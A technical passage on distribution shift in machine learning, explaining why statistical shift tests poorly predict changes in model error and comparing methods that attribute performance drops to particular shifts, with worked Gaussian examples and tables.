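The change in expected loss is the sum, over all combinations of inputs and label, of the change in probability times the model's loss. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result in the form E_source[(r − 1)ℓ], where r is the target density divided by the source density and ℓ is the loss. With the 0/1 loss, combinations that the model gets right contribute nothing, so the change in the error rate equals the change in the probability of the *mistake region*, the set of combinations that the model gets wrong. A shift that only moves probability among cases the model gets right therefore leaves the error rate unchanged, however large the shift.

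Two models that face the same shift therefore get the same flags, but their risks can change by very different amounts. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the difference is as large as possible. The inputs are two numbers between −1 and 1, and the label is positive when they have the same sign. The first number is always negative in the source and always positive in the target. A linear classifier trained on the source would learn to predict a positive label whenever the second number is negative, which is always right in the source and always wrong in the target. A model that checks the sign of the two numbers' product is always right in both.

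A test on the inputs flags the first number whichever model is in use. The error rate goes from 0% to 100% for the linear classifier and stays at 0% for the other model. Any rule for assessing harm based only on the flags or the size of the test statistics gives the same answer for both models, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Adding the model's prediction to the table as an extra column does not enable tests of full conditionals to show an effect on performance. If the model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, the inputs determine that column exactly, so its full conditional is the same in the source and the target. A marginal test could detect a change in the predictions, but as with the sepsis alerts during COVID-19, the new predictions may be correct.

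### A worked example with one input

Zhang and colleagues analyse a case simple enough to calculate both the size of a shift and its effect on the risk. The input X has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 0.5. The label is Y = θX plus normal noise with variance 0.25. The model predicts 0.9X, and the loss is the squared error. In the source, μ = 0 and θ = 1.

For any model that predicts φX, the risk is

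R = (θ − φ)²(0.5 + μ²) + 0.25

The first term comes from the gap between the model's slope and the true slope, and it grows as the inputs move away from zero. The second term is noise that no model can predict. For the model 0.9X, the source risk is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.255.

The KL divergence measures the size of each shift. Moving the mean from μ₁ to μ₂ changes only P(X) and gives a divergence of (μ₂ − μ₁)²/(2 × 0.5). Moving the slope from θ₁ to θ₂ while μ = 0 changes only P(Y|X) and gives (θ₂ − θ₁)² × 0.5/(2 × 0.25). These formulas follow the derivation in the paper's appendix. The summary table in the main text has an error in the second formula, whose denominator uses the variance of X instead of the variance of the noise.

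The next table applies the formulas to three shifts. It adds two models, X and 0.5X, to the one that Zhang and colleagues use. Divergences are in nats, the unit that corresponds to natural logarithms.

| Shift | KL divergence | Change in risk, model 0.9X | Change in risk, model X | Change in risk, model 0.5X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ from 0 to 2 | 4 nats | +0.040 | 0 | +1.000 |
| θ from 1 to 0.5 | 0.25 nats | +0.075 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
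| θ from 1 to 0.9 | 0.01 nats | −0.005 | +0.005 | −0.045 |

For the model 0.9X, the shift in μ has 16 times the divergence of the fall in θ to 0.5, but it adds only about half as much to the risk. The shift in μ is also far easier to detect. Its divergence is 4 nats, so a typical target record is about 55 (e⁴) times as likely under the target distribution as under the source, and a handful of records is enough. For the fall in θ, the divergence is 0.25 nats and a typical target record is only about 1.3 times as likely. A monitor with little data would probably notice the shift in μ first, even though it does less damage.

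The two changes in θ produce the same flags. Each alters the full conditional of Y and, because X directly causes Y, that of X as well. Yet the fall to 0.5 raises the risk of the model 0.9X, while the fall to 0.9 lowers it by making the true slope equal the model's. The fall to 0.5 also lowers the risk of the model 0.5X, whose slope was wrong for the source but happens to match the target.

One possible remedy is to give more weight to flags on the features that the model relies on. Zhang and colleagues built a baseline that does this, to compare with their own method. It tests which distributions have changed, then scores the flagged features with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the model's inputs. It rescales the scores so that they add up to the fall in performance. Zhang and colleagues note two major flaws in the baseline. It cannot assign any of the fall to variables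 that the model does not use, or to a change in how the label arises.

The table also shows that a feature's importance measures its influence on the prediction, not on the error. The model 0.5X responds least to X, so X has the lowest importance there, but the shift in μ harms this model most because it responds too little. The baseline averages the absolute values of the SHAP scores, which removes their signs, so it cannot distinguish a shift that raised the risk from one that partly offset the damage.

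### Variables and metrics that a shift leaves unaffected

Some shifts cannot affect a model's performance. Suppose a hospital records which of two clerks registered each patient, and patients go to whichever desk is free, regardless of their condition. One clerk starts working part-time, and her share of registrations drops from 50% to 20%. With enough records, a test will correctly flag the clerk column. But if the model does not use that column, its risk does not change, because the joint distribution of its inputs and the label is still the same.

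Operators still cannot ignore every flag on a variable outside the model. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a variable G influences the label and two of the model's three inputs, but is not itself an input. The model can learn to infer G from those two inputs and the label from G, so a change in P(Y|G) can alter its accuracy. To dismiss a flag on an unused variable, the operator would have to know that the joint distribution of the model's inputs and the label is unchanged, and checking this requires labels.

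A large shift in one of the model's own inputs may also have little effect on performance, either because the model hardly relies on that input or because the chosen metric is insensitive to that kind of shift (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*).

Whether a shift appears to improve or harm performance can depend on the metric. For example, suppose a diagnostic model detects 80% of the patients who have a disease and gives a false positive for 5% of the others. If a label shift halves the prevalence from 10% to 5%, the model's accuracy rises from 93.5% to 94.25%, but its precision falls from 64% to about 46%.

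| Metric | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of ill patients detected) | 80% | 80% |
| Precision (share of positive results that are correct) | 64% | 46% |
| Error rate | 6.5% | 5.75% |

Recall stays the same, precision gets worse and the error rate improves. A clinic that acts on every positive result might well consider this shift damaging, although it is benign if risk is measured by the error rate. A shift test gives the same result whichever metric the clinic cares about.

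### Testing the label as well as the inputs

Tests that cover only the inputs can also miss shifts that affect performance. Kulinski and colleagues focus mainly on this setting, where there is no label to test. In the Gaussian example, an input test would raise an alarm when μ moves to 2. When θ falls to 0.5, the distribution of X stays the same, so the test is no more likely to raise an alarm than if there were no shift. The undetected shift harms the performance of the model 0.9X nearly twice as much as the detected one.

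Including the label as a variable makes changes in θ detectable, but it does not show whether they are harmful. Given enough records, the test will flag a fall in θ to 0.9 just as it flags a fall to 0.5. An operator who has target labels can also estimate the risk directly by averaging the loss on those records, without modelling any conditional distribution.

The direct estimate can need much more data than a shift test, though. An operator would need roughly 1,200 labelled records from each distribution to detect the increase of 0.04 that follows the shift in μ, with 80% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting the shift itself would take only three unlabelled records from each, if the variance of X is known. So a shift test can easily detect a change that, in this case, barely affects the model.

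### Shifts that cancel

When several things change at once, their effects on the risk can offset each other. In the earlier example with two equally common groups, the model errs on 5% of group A and 20% of group B, so the risk is 12.5%. If the mix moves to 80% A and 20% B, and the error rate in group A rises to about 10.6%, the risk is still 12.5%.

P(X) and P(Y|X) have both changed, so a test with labels correctly raises an alarm. Feng and colleagues divide a change in performance into signed terms by replacing the factors of the source distribution with those of the target, one after another. In this example, replacing the mix of groups lowers the error rate by 4.5 percentage points. Replacing the relation between label and inputs then raises it by 4.5 points, so the total change in the error rate is zero.

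Members of group A, who now make up four-fifths of the users, get about twice as many wrong predictions as before. The shift still counts as benign because harm is defined by overall risk, an average that does not show this increase. An operator who wants to protect group A has to monitor that group's risk separately and set a tolerance for it.

Cancellation can also hide a reason to retrain. In the Gaussian example, suppose θ falls from 1 to 0.5 and the noise variance falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The model X had the lowest possible risk in the source, 0.25. Its risk in the target is also 0.25, but only half of that is noise. The other half comes from the model's slope, which is now wrong, so retraining could reduce the risk to 0.125.

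Conversely, even a confirmed rise in risk does not show that a new model would do better. If the noise increases and nothing else changes, every model's risk rises and retraining cannot lower it. Hinder and colleagues prove that a rise in a trained model's loss and a benefit from retraining occur together if the lowest achievable loss stays constant and the learning algorithm finds the best model given enough data. When the lowest achievable loss changes, either can occur without the other.

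### Large samples and minimum effect sizes

With enough data, a test will detect shifts that are too small to matter. For two samples of n records each, the z-statistic for a difference in means is the difference, measured in standard deviations, divided by √(2/n). If the mean of a feature moves by 0.02 standard deviations and each sample has a million records, z is about 14, far beyond any usual threshold. In the Gaussian example, the same movement in X would raise the risk of the model 0.9X by 0.000002.

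Requiring a minimum effect size in addition to statistical significance, as many analysts would, removes the trivial alarms, but the size of a shift is still a poor guide to its harm. If the tolerance ε is 0.05, the fall in θ to 0.5 is the only one of the three shifts in the Gaussian table that harms the model 0.9X. No minimum divergence would flag this shift alone. A threshold of 1 nat would miss it but flag the benign shift in μ, and a threshold of 0.2 nats would flag both.

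### What a small distance guarantees

A small enough distance can rule out harm, however. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, then

|R_target − R_source| ≤ M × TV(p, q)

where TV is the total variation between the joint distributions of inputs and label. For the 0/1 loss, M is 1 and the proof is short. The change in the error rate is the change in the probability of one event, the mistake region, and total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event.

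For other losses, subtracting M/2 from the loss at every point doesn't change the difference in risk, because p and q each have a total probability of 1. The loss then lies between −M/2 and M/2, and the integral of |q − p| is twice the total variation, which gives the bound. Nguyen and colleagues state the bound for accuracy with an extra factor of 2, which is valid but looser than necessary.

The bound is the best theoretical argument for monitoring distributions, because it holds for every model. If the feature whose mean moved by 0.02 standard deviations is normally distributed and nothing else has changed, the total variation distance is about 0.008, so no classifier's error rate can have risen by more than 0.8 percentage points. An operator who tolerates a rise of 1 point could safely ignore that alarm.

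A large distance does not show that performance got worse. When the mix of groups A and B shifts from 50/50 to 80/20, the total variation is 0.30, so the bound allows the error rate to change by up to 30 points, but it actually falls by 4.5 points. No smaller bound could hold for all models, because the error rate of a model that was always wrong about group A and always right about group B would rise by 30 points, from 50% to 80%.

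Hinder and colleagues make a similar point about learning guarantees that bound the target risk by the source risk plus a measure of discrepancy. These bounds describe the worst case, which is unlikely in practice. For binary classifiers based on kernels (functions that measure the similarity of two records), they show that the discrepancy is a *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance closely related to the statistic in popular label-free drift detectors. The MMD can be large even if the shift does not affect the decision boundary.

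The bound also holds only for a loss with a maximum, and squared error has none. If 0.1% of records move from a region where the loss is near zero to one where it is 1,000, the total variation is only 0.001, but the risk rises by about 1.

The greatest practical difficulty with the bound is that it requires evidence that the distance is small, which a non-significant test doesn't provide. Suppose an operator compares 100 source records with 100 target records, and group B's true share has risen from 50% to 60%. The total variation distance is 0.10, but a test at the 5% level would detect the shift only about 30% of the time. Even if both samples contained exactly 50 records from each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±14 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 19,000 records from each distribution.

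That calculation is for a single variable with two values. With 25 such variables there are nearly 34 million possible combinations, so estimating each probability separately is impractical. A classifier can estimate the distance without listing the combinations, but it tends to underestimate it. Twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, the estimate that Barrabés and colleagues use, equals the total variation distance only for the best possible classifier. Apart from sampling error, any other classifier gives a lower value. A high estimate is therefore good evidence of a large distance, but a low one may only mean that the classifier failed to find the difference.

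An upper bound on the total variation distance between the input distributions limits the change in risk only if P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given inputs, has stayed the same.

### Flags as an early warning

Although a flag does not prove that a shift is harmful, operators may still use it as an early warning to investigate, since inputs arrive long before labels. These warnings are more useful the more often flagged shifts turn out to be harmful.

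Some evidence suggests that input shifts often affect performance. Hinder and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on 11 standard datasets and changed the input distribution while keeping P(Y|X) fixed. Accuracy fell significantly for every combination of model and dataset except two, where the results were inconclusive. They created the shifts by dividing the input space with a random decision tree, which probably forced the models to predict in regions where they had seen little training data. Gradual shifts in a deployed system's inputs may be much milder.

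Nguyen and colleagues found that a sensitive test may barely distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. They collected 14 shifts in tabular, image and text data, and counted the seven that lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points as harmful and the other seven as benign. A two-sample test based on the MMD, set to a false alarm rate of 5% on data without a shift, raised alarms on 68% to 100% of batches under the harmful shifts, but also on every batch under five of the benign shifts. Under one of these five, the accuracy of a model that predicted whether people had high incomes rose by 9.4 points in the target.

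If all 14 shifts count equally, an alarm from this test raises the probability that a shift is harmful from 50% to about 53%. The figure could be quite different for deployed models, because the datasets are a benchmark rather than a sample of what those models encounter. But the result shows that an alarm can be almost no evidence of harm even when the test detects nearly every harmful shift.

For some purposes, correctly locating a shift is useful whether or not the model's error has changed. The operator of a sensor network, for example, wants to find a compromised sensor even if it has not yet made any predictions worse, because the attacker may do more harm later. Kulinski and colleagues designed their test for this task.

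## Attributing a change in performance to particular shifts

When a model's error has risen and several distributions have changed, an operator has to decide which change to deal with first. Attribution methods divide the rise in error among the shifts. The best-known of these methods is based on one that divides the change in the distribution itself.

### Dividing the change in a distribution

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start from a causal graph and one sample from each distribution. The joint distribution is a product of mechanisms, so the KL divergence between target q and source p is a sum with one term for each mechanism:

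KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_j E_q[KL(q(x_j | parents of x_j) ‖ p(x_j | parents of x_j))]

The expectation is over the target distribution of the parents. Each mechanism's contribution is non-negative, and an unchanged mechanism contributes zero. In the earlier chain A → B → C, where only B's mechanism changed, tests of full conditionals flagged A as well as B, but the formula assigns the whole divergence, about 0.19 nats, to B. Budhathoki and colleagues likewise point out that the test of Kulinski and colleagues does not condition on direct causes and so cannot explain why a distribution changed.

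The simple sum no longer works if the operator asks about a change in one variable, such as a fall in a retailer's average stock. In that case, Budhathoki and colleagues replace the source mechanisms with the target ones, one at a time, and record how much each replacement changes the average. The effect of each replacement can depend on which mechanisms they have already replaced, so they take its mean over all possible orders. This mean is the *Shapley value*, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings by how much each player adds on joining.

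Sampling noise alone would give every mechanism some share of the change. To prevent this, Budhathoki and colleagues first test whether each variable's distribution given its direct causes differs between the samples. If they find no difference, they set that mechanism's contribution to zero. The test is another conditional two-sample test, and with continuous causes it needs the same kind of smoothness assumptions as a test of full conditionals.

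Their case study uses 30,718 US census records from 1994 to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. In their graph, education influences occupation, and both influence income. They attributed almost the entire gap to the mechanism of occupation given education. But they kept only two of the 14 available attributes besides income, and with a different selection they might have attributed the gap to another mechanism.

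Researchers still use the approach. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes swapping mechanisms between time windows to trace shifts through a machine-learning system. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) applies the attribution to a graph learned from data.

### From the distribution to the risk

Zhang and colleagues keep the mechanisms and the averaging over orders, but they divide the change in the model's risk. The mechanisms are the players. A *coalition* C is a set of mechanisms that take their target form while all the others keep their source form. Its value is the resulting change in risk:

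v(C) = R_C − R_source

where R_C is the model's risk under this hybrid distribution. With n mechanisms, the attribution to mechanism d is

a_d = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {d}) − v(C)]

The sum covers every coalition C that excludes d, and |C| is the number of members in C. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of C come before d. Ten mechanisms have 1,024 coalitions, and each further mechanism doubles that number, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations for large graphs.

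Most of these hybrid distributions never occur in reality, so nobody can collect data from them. Zhang and colleagues estimate their risks by reweighting source records. A record's weight is the product of the density ratios of the mechanisms in the coalition:

w_C(x, y) = Π q_d(x, y) / p_d(x, y), over all d in C

R_C = E_source[w_C(X, Y) ℓ(f(X), Y)]

For each mechanism, one classifier learns to tell source from target records using the variable and its direct causes, and another learns to do so using the direct causes alone. Dividing the first classifier's odds by the second's gives the density ratio for the conditional distribution.

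If the weights are exact, the attributions have four useful properties:

- They add up to R_target − R_source.
- An unchanged mechanism gets zero.
- A mechanism also gets zero if its change never affects the risk, whatever else has changed. The clerk column in the earlier hospital example would get zero.
- Exchanging source and target reverses every sign. This isn't generally true of the KL attribution, because the divergence itself is asymmetric.

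The method requires a known graph with every variable observed, overlapping support for each mechanism, and a shift that consists of independent changes to the mechanisms. Estimating the weight for the label's mechanism requires labels from both distributions, so the method can explain a loss of performance once labels have arrived but cannot be used to predict one.

Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show why they need the causal graph. Suppose a model predicts Y as φX and is evaluated by squared error. In the first case, X causes Y and the mean of X shifts from μ₁ to μ₂. In the second, Y causes X and the mean of Y shifts from μ₁ to μ₂. With a slope of 1 in both cases, the risk changes by the same amount, (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²). The correct attribution is to X in the first case and to Y in the second, but the change in risk is not enough to distinguish the cases.

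### Two shifts at once

In the earlier Gaussian example, the model 0.9X has a risk of (θ − 0.9)²(0.5 + μ²) + 0.25. If μ moves from 0 to 2 while θ falls from 1 to 0.5, there are four coalitions.

| Mechanisms in target form | Risk | Change from source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.255 | 0 |
| P(X) | 0.295 | +0.040 |
| P(Y\|X) | 0.330 | +0.075 |
| Both | 0.970 | +0.715 |

The separate effects add up to only 0.115. The other 0.600 is an *interaction* that arises because the wrong slope causes larger errors when the inputs are far from zero, and the shift in μ moves them there. If P(X) changes first, it adds 0.040 and P(Y|X) then adds 0.675. In the opposite order, P(Y|X) adds 0.075 and P(X) then adds 0.640. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.340 for P(X) and 0.375 for P(Y|X), so each mechanism is assigned its separate effect plus half of the interaction.

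The KL method would assign 4 nats to P(X) and 2.25 nats to P(Y|X), which makes the input shift look nearly twice as important. The figure for P(Y|X) was only 0.25 nats when θ changed alone. It is higher here because the method weights the change in slope by the target inputs, which are now larger. The method also gives the same figures for every model. For the model 0.5X, the attributions in terms of risk are +0.500 for P(X) and −0.625 for P(Y|X), because the new slope fits that model exactly.

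### Experiments with planted shifts

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the simulation in which a variable G influences the label and two of the model's three inputs. They generated 20,000 records for each environment and trained a logistic regression that classified 87% of source cases correctly. They then changed one or two mechanisms and compared five ways to divide the change in accuracy.

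| What receives the attribution | Result |
|---|---|
| Mechanisms in the correct graph | The change went to the mechanisms that had shifted |
| Marginal distributions | Large attributions to the third input, without regard to conditional relations |
| Full conditionals | The largest attribution was mostly right, but with much noise, especially after two shifts |
| Mechanisms, by KL divergence | Sizes varied wildly when several mechanisms shifted |
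| Shifted inputs, by SHAP importance | Nothing could go to the label's mechanism |

In one setting, both P(Y|G) and the relation between the first input and the label changed. The method attributed the whole fall in performance to P(Y|G), which is plausible because the model relied mainly on the third input, from which it could infer G. For most of the comparison, though, Zhang and colleagues judged the results from plots and didn't calculate an error score for each method.

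A test on coloured images of digits shows that the attributions depend on the model. Each image is labelled by whether its digit is 5 or higher, with a quarter of the labels flipped, and the colour matches the label in 85% of source images. One network, trained in the standard way, relied on the colour. When the relation between colour and label changed, the method attributed the whole fall in this network's accuracy to that change. A second network, trained to do well on its worst-performing group, used the colour much less, and the method attributed almost no change in accuracy to the same shift.

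Zhang and colleagues also generated faces from a graph of nine attributes, such as baldness and smiling, and perturbed the mechanisms of one to six attributes. They told the method how many mechanisms had changed and checked whether it gave the changed ones the largest attributions. The method's accuracy was 100% for one perturbed mechanism, 72% for two and 85% to 93% for three to six. If accuracy is the share of perturbed mechanisms in the chosen set, random choice would score 67% on average with six, so the results for fewer perturbed mechanisms are more informative. Some of the method's errors are legitimate, because not every perturbation affected the model's accuracy.

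### Intensive-care records and tumour images

The intensive-care study is closer to practice. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in four hospitals in the US Midwest and applied it to four hospitals in the South, with only 250 target records. They measured performance by the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Earlier work had found only small drops in performance between these regions, so Zhang and colleagues created a shift by making patients under 63 five times as likely as older ones to enter the Midwest sample.

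The Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that rise, or 29.5%, to the age distribution. This confirms that the method detected the planted shift, but not that the attribution is the right size, because nobody knows the true contributions of the natural differences between the regions.

Zhang and colleagues then added older patients to the training data. They report that performance in the South improved by 10.8% and that the drop between regions shrank by 36.6%. These percentages have the same digits as the two Brier-score figures, 0.0108 and 0.0366, so one pair may be a copying error. Zhang and colleagues also found that the new model did better than models trained on the merged datasets or on the few target records alone, which is more useful to an operator choosing a remedy.

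The other case study uses Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from five hospitals. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on each hospital's images, tested each model on the other four hospitals and attributed most of the drops in performance to shifts in P(X) rather than P(Y|X). They note that this agrees with earlier findings that adapting models with unlabelled images helps on this dataset. The evidence is indirect, since the true attributions are unknown. The assumption of overlapping support is also doubtful if equipment or staining makes one hospital's images easy to tell from another's.

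### Input shift and concept shift without a graph

A coarser question needs much less causal knowledge. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, ask only how much of the loss comes from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in P(Y|X). Let r_p(x) and r_q(x) be the model's expected loss at input x in the source and the target. Comparing them makes sense only for inputs that occur in both, so Cai and colleagues define a *shared distribution* S with density proportional to

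p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is high where both densities are high, and near zero where either is near zero. The change in risk then has three parts:

R_target − R_source = (E_S[r_p] − E_p[r_p]) + E_S[r_q − r_p] + (E_q[r_q] − E_S[r_q])

The first part is large if inputs that were already difficult in the source are more common in the target. The second is the effect of concept shift on inputs found in both source and target. The third is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source. The weights come from a classifier that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs. Unlike ordinary importance weights, they cannot become huge just because an input is rare in the source.

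Cai and colleagues tested this on models that use US census data to predict whether a person has a job. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost to each part, and the effect of a remedy that fits the diagnosis.

| Shift | Harder familiar inputs | Concept shift | Rare or new inputs | Remedy and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without data on education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education: 61% → 70% |
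| People up to 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect more data on all ages: 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the training data: 69% → 80% |

The standard errors were at most about 1.3 points, so the main part stands out in each row. Because Cai and colleagues built these shifts themselves, they knew which remedy should work. But an analyst who saw only the 6.3 points in the first row would have to guess that education was the missing variable.

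They also used the split to explain why a popular remedy fails on satellite images. The remedy trains a network so that its internal features look alike in source and target. Compared with standard training, it cut the loss from shifted features from 7.4 to 1.7 points, but the loss from a changed relation between label and features rose from about zero to 5.3, so the total hardly changed. Making the features look alike had apparently removed the difference between the inputs but made their relation to the label less stable.

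### Finer detail with a partial ordering

Feng and colleagues aim to give detail about individual variables without a full graph. The analyst divides the inputs into baseline variables W, such as age and sex, and other variables Z, such as diagnoses. The distribution then factors into P(W), P(Z|W) and P(Y|W,Z). Replacing these factors one at a time, in that order, gives a term for each, and the terms add up to the change in risk.

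Within the terms for Z and Y, Feng and colleagues score each set of variables s by how well a shift in s alone reproduces the full shift:

score(s) = 1 − E[(Δ_s − Δ)²] / E[Δ²]

For the diagnoses, Δ is the change in loss for people with given baseline values when all of P(Z|W) shifts, and Δ_s is the change when only the variables in s shift. Suppose a full shift raises the error by 10 points for older people and lowers it by 10 for younger people. If shifting one diagnosis alone changes the error by +5 and −5 points, that diagnosis scores 1 − 25/100 = 0.75. Shapley values then divide the score among the variables.

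The score can find the variables behind shifts whose effects cancel on average, as in this example, where the overall effect is zero if the age groups are equally common. But squaring removes the signs, and the score measures how much of the pattern a variable explains, so an operator can't read it as points of error added or removed.

Feng and colleagues still have to assume what a shift in s alone would look like, and for the diagnoses they treat the variables in s as causes of the others. An assumption that contradicts the true causal graph should reproduce the pattern poorly and score low. In a simulation where Z₁ causes Z₂ and only Z₁ shifts, their method correctly ranked Z₁ first, while three alternatives ranked Z₂ higher.

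A model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days was 70% accurate in the general population but 53% accurate in patients with heart failure, with 3,750 records in each group. The drop came mainly from differences in the inputs. A simple test of means flagged nearly every variable, whereas Feng and colleagues' method picked out two diagnoses, one for drug-related or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance-use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because over 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to determine which diagnosis mattered more.

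A second model predicted who has public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mostly because of concept shift, and annual income contributed significantly more than any of the other 30 variables. Feng and colleagues suggest differences in the cost of living as a possible reason. The true attribution is not known in either case, so the interpretations are hypotheses to investigate.

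Their method cannot divide the effect of P(W) among the baseline variables, and it requires overlapping support. Feng and colleagues also point out that importance scores depend on which variables are in the analysis, and nobody can include every possible explanation.

### Wrong graphs and missing variables

A wrong graph can produce attributions that look reasonable and still add up to the right total. Suppose only θ changes in the Gaussian example, from 1 to 0.5, so the risk of the model 0.9X rises by 0.075. The correct graph attributes all of this to P(Y|X). An analyst who reverses the arrow would instead attribute it to changes in P(Y) and P(X|Y). The variance of Y falls from 0.75 to 0.375, which alone lowers the risk by 0.060, and the change in P(X|Y) raises it by 0.135.

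| Graph | Attributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y (correct) | P(X): 0; P(Y\|X): +0.075 | +0.075 |
| Y → X (wrong) | P(Y): −0.060; P(X\|Y): +0.135 | +0.075 |

An analyst using the wrong graph would report that a shift in the labels had helped the model, although no separate label shift occurred. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison and concluded that attributions from a wrong graph may still be meaningful but are less succinct. That conclusion seems too mild for a case like this, where the graph creates an apparent benefit. Data alone often cannot determine the direction of an arrow in the graph, and Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley values are then not identifiable either.

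A missing variable can also make an attribution misleading, even if every arrow in the causal graph is correct. Cai and colleagues' employment model was affected by a concept shift because people in Maryland tend to be more educated and the model had no data on education. If education were included, at least part of that difference between the states would count as a shift in the inputs. An attribution to P(Y|X) may therefore mean that the relation between X and Y has changed, or that the analyst has left out a cause of Y.

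### Unstable weights

Even with the correct graph, the weights may be too variable to use. In the two-shift Gaussian case, the mean squared input weight for moving μ to 2 is e⁸, or about 3,000, so by a common rule of thumb 10,000 weighted source records are about as informative as three unweighted ones. Almost no source records lie where most target records are, even though the supports overlap completely in theory.

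Zhang and colleagues measured the resulting errors on a milder Gaussian shift with known answers. The exact attribution to P(Y|X) was about 0.169, so always estimating zero would give a mean squared error of 0.028. With weights from boosted decision trees, the method they used in the main experiments, the error was no lower than this at 1,000 samples (0.031) or 5,000 samples (0.030). It fell to 0.014 at 10,000 samples and 0.002 at 50,000. For samples of 20 to 200, the error varied erratically between 0.013 and 0.068.

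The intensive-care study had only 250 target records. Its source sample was much larger and the Brier score is bounded, so its errors may be smaller than in the Gaussian test. But Zhang and colleagues' method gives no confidence intervals, so an attribution of 0.0108 is hard to judge.

Feng and colleagues reduce the problem by combining the weights with a model of the expected loss, so that errors in one partly compensate for errors in the other. In their simulations, the coverage of nominal 90% confidence intervals approached 90% as the samples grew, while the coverage of intervals based on the uncorrected estimates did not. Cai and colleagues also provide standard errors. Neither correction helps with inputs absent from the source sample.

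### The causal meaning of an equal split

Even with perfect data, the methods could still disagree because they use different rules for dividing an interaction. In the two-shift Gaussian case, these rules give very different answers.

| Rule | P(X) | P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs first, as in Feng and colleagues | 0.040 | 0.675 |
| Average over both orders, as in Zhang and colleagues | 0.340 | 0.375 |
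| Shared distribution, as in Cai and colleagues | 0.531 | 0.184 |

All three rows add up to 0.715. Cai and colleagues' rule attributes most of the rise to the input shift because it compares the two slopes only at inputs common to both distributions, which lie around 1. It counts the greater error that the wrong slope causes at larger inputs as part of the input shift. Cai and colleagues call some of the distinctions between their two input terms somewhat arbitrary.

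The argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, such as giving the same share to two players who add the same amount to every coalition. But the shares don't measure the effect of an intervention. Reversing the shift in μ would lower the target risk by 0.640, and reversing the change in θ would lower it by 0.675, while the Shapley attributions are only 0.340 and 0.375. The attributions also differ from the separate effects of 0.040 and 0.075, and from the successive changes in risk that a monitor would record if one shift had happened months before the other.

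The attributions also depend on how finely the analyst divides the system. Suppose X is the sum of two independent variables, and the mean of each moves from 0 to 1. If each variable has its own mechanism in the graph, the attribution to P(Y|X) falls from 0.375 to 0.325 and the combined attribution to the two inputs is 0.390, even though the data and the model are unchanged.

The coalition values have a clearer causal meaning. If the graph is correct, each value is the change in risk that would follow if only the mechanisms in that coalition changed. When there are only a few mechanisms, an operator can use these values to see the effect of each shift alone and the benefit of reversing it.

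Often the operator can't reverse a shift and can only change the model. Here, retraining to the new slope would give the model 0.5X and cut the target risk from 0.970 to 0.250, which removes both the part attributed to the inputs and the part attributed to concept shift. The size of an attribution therefore doesn't show how much a particular repair would reduce the risk. The operator has to test the repaired model on labelled target data to find that out.

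## Testing for a rise in error instead of a change in the data

An operator who wants alarms only for harmful shifts can test directly whether the model's risk has risen. Podkopaev and Ramdas based such a monitor on their distinction between harmful and benign shifts. It compares the model's losses on labelled target data with those on labelled source data, without modelling either distribution.

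### Two null hypotheses

A shift test has the null hypothesis p_target = p_source, and a risk test has R_target ≤ R_source + ε. Equal distributions give equal risks, so the second hypothesis is true whenever the first is. But the distributions can differ without the risk rising by more than ε, as one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations shows. It uses the two round clouds from their label-shift example, with centres two units apart instead of four, so the classes overlap heavily. In the source, 25% of records belong to class 1, and the model is the best possible classifier for that mix. It favours class 0, the more common class, so it misclassifies about 33% of class 1 but only 6% of class 0. The next table gives the model's error rate for several class mixes and applies a tolerance of 5 percentage points.

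| Share of class 1 in the target | Error rate | Distributions equal? | Risk within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no shift) | 12.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 8.7% | No | Yes |
| 40% | 16.7% | No | Yes |
| 75% | 26.0% | No | No |

With 200 labelled records from each distribution, a two-sample test at the 5% level would detect the fall from 25% to 10% about 98% of the time. Rejecting equality would be correct, but the model now makes fewer errors. The risk test should not raise an alarm here, only in the last row.

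### From two bounds to an alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a loss with a known minimum and maximum, and a tolerance ε.
2. Use a labelled source sample to calculate an upper bound U on the source risk. The probability that U is too low is at most δ_S.
3. As target labels arrive, keep updating a lower bound L_t on the target risk. The probability that L_t is ever too high is at most δ_T.
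4. Raise an alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε.

The loss needs a maximum because a finite sample can't rule out rare, very large losses. The error rate and the Brier score have a maximum, but the logarithmic loss does not.

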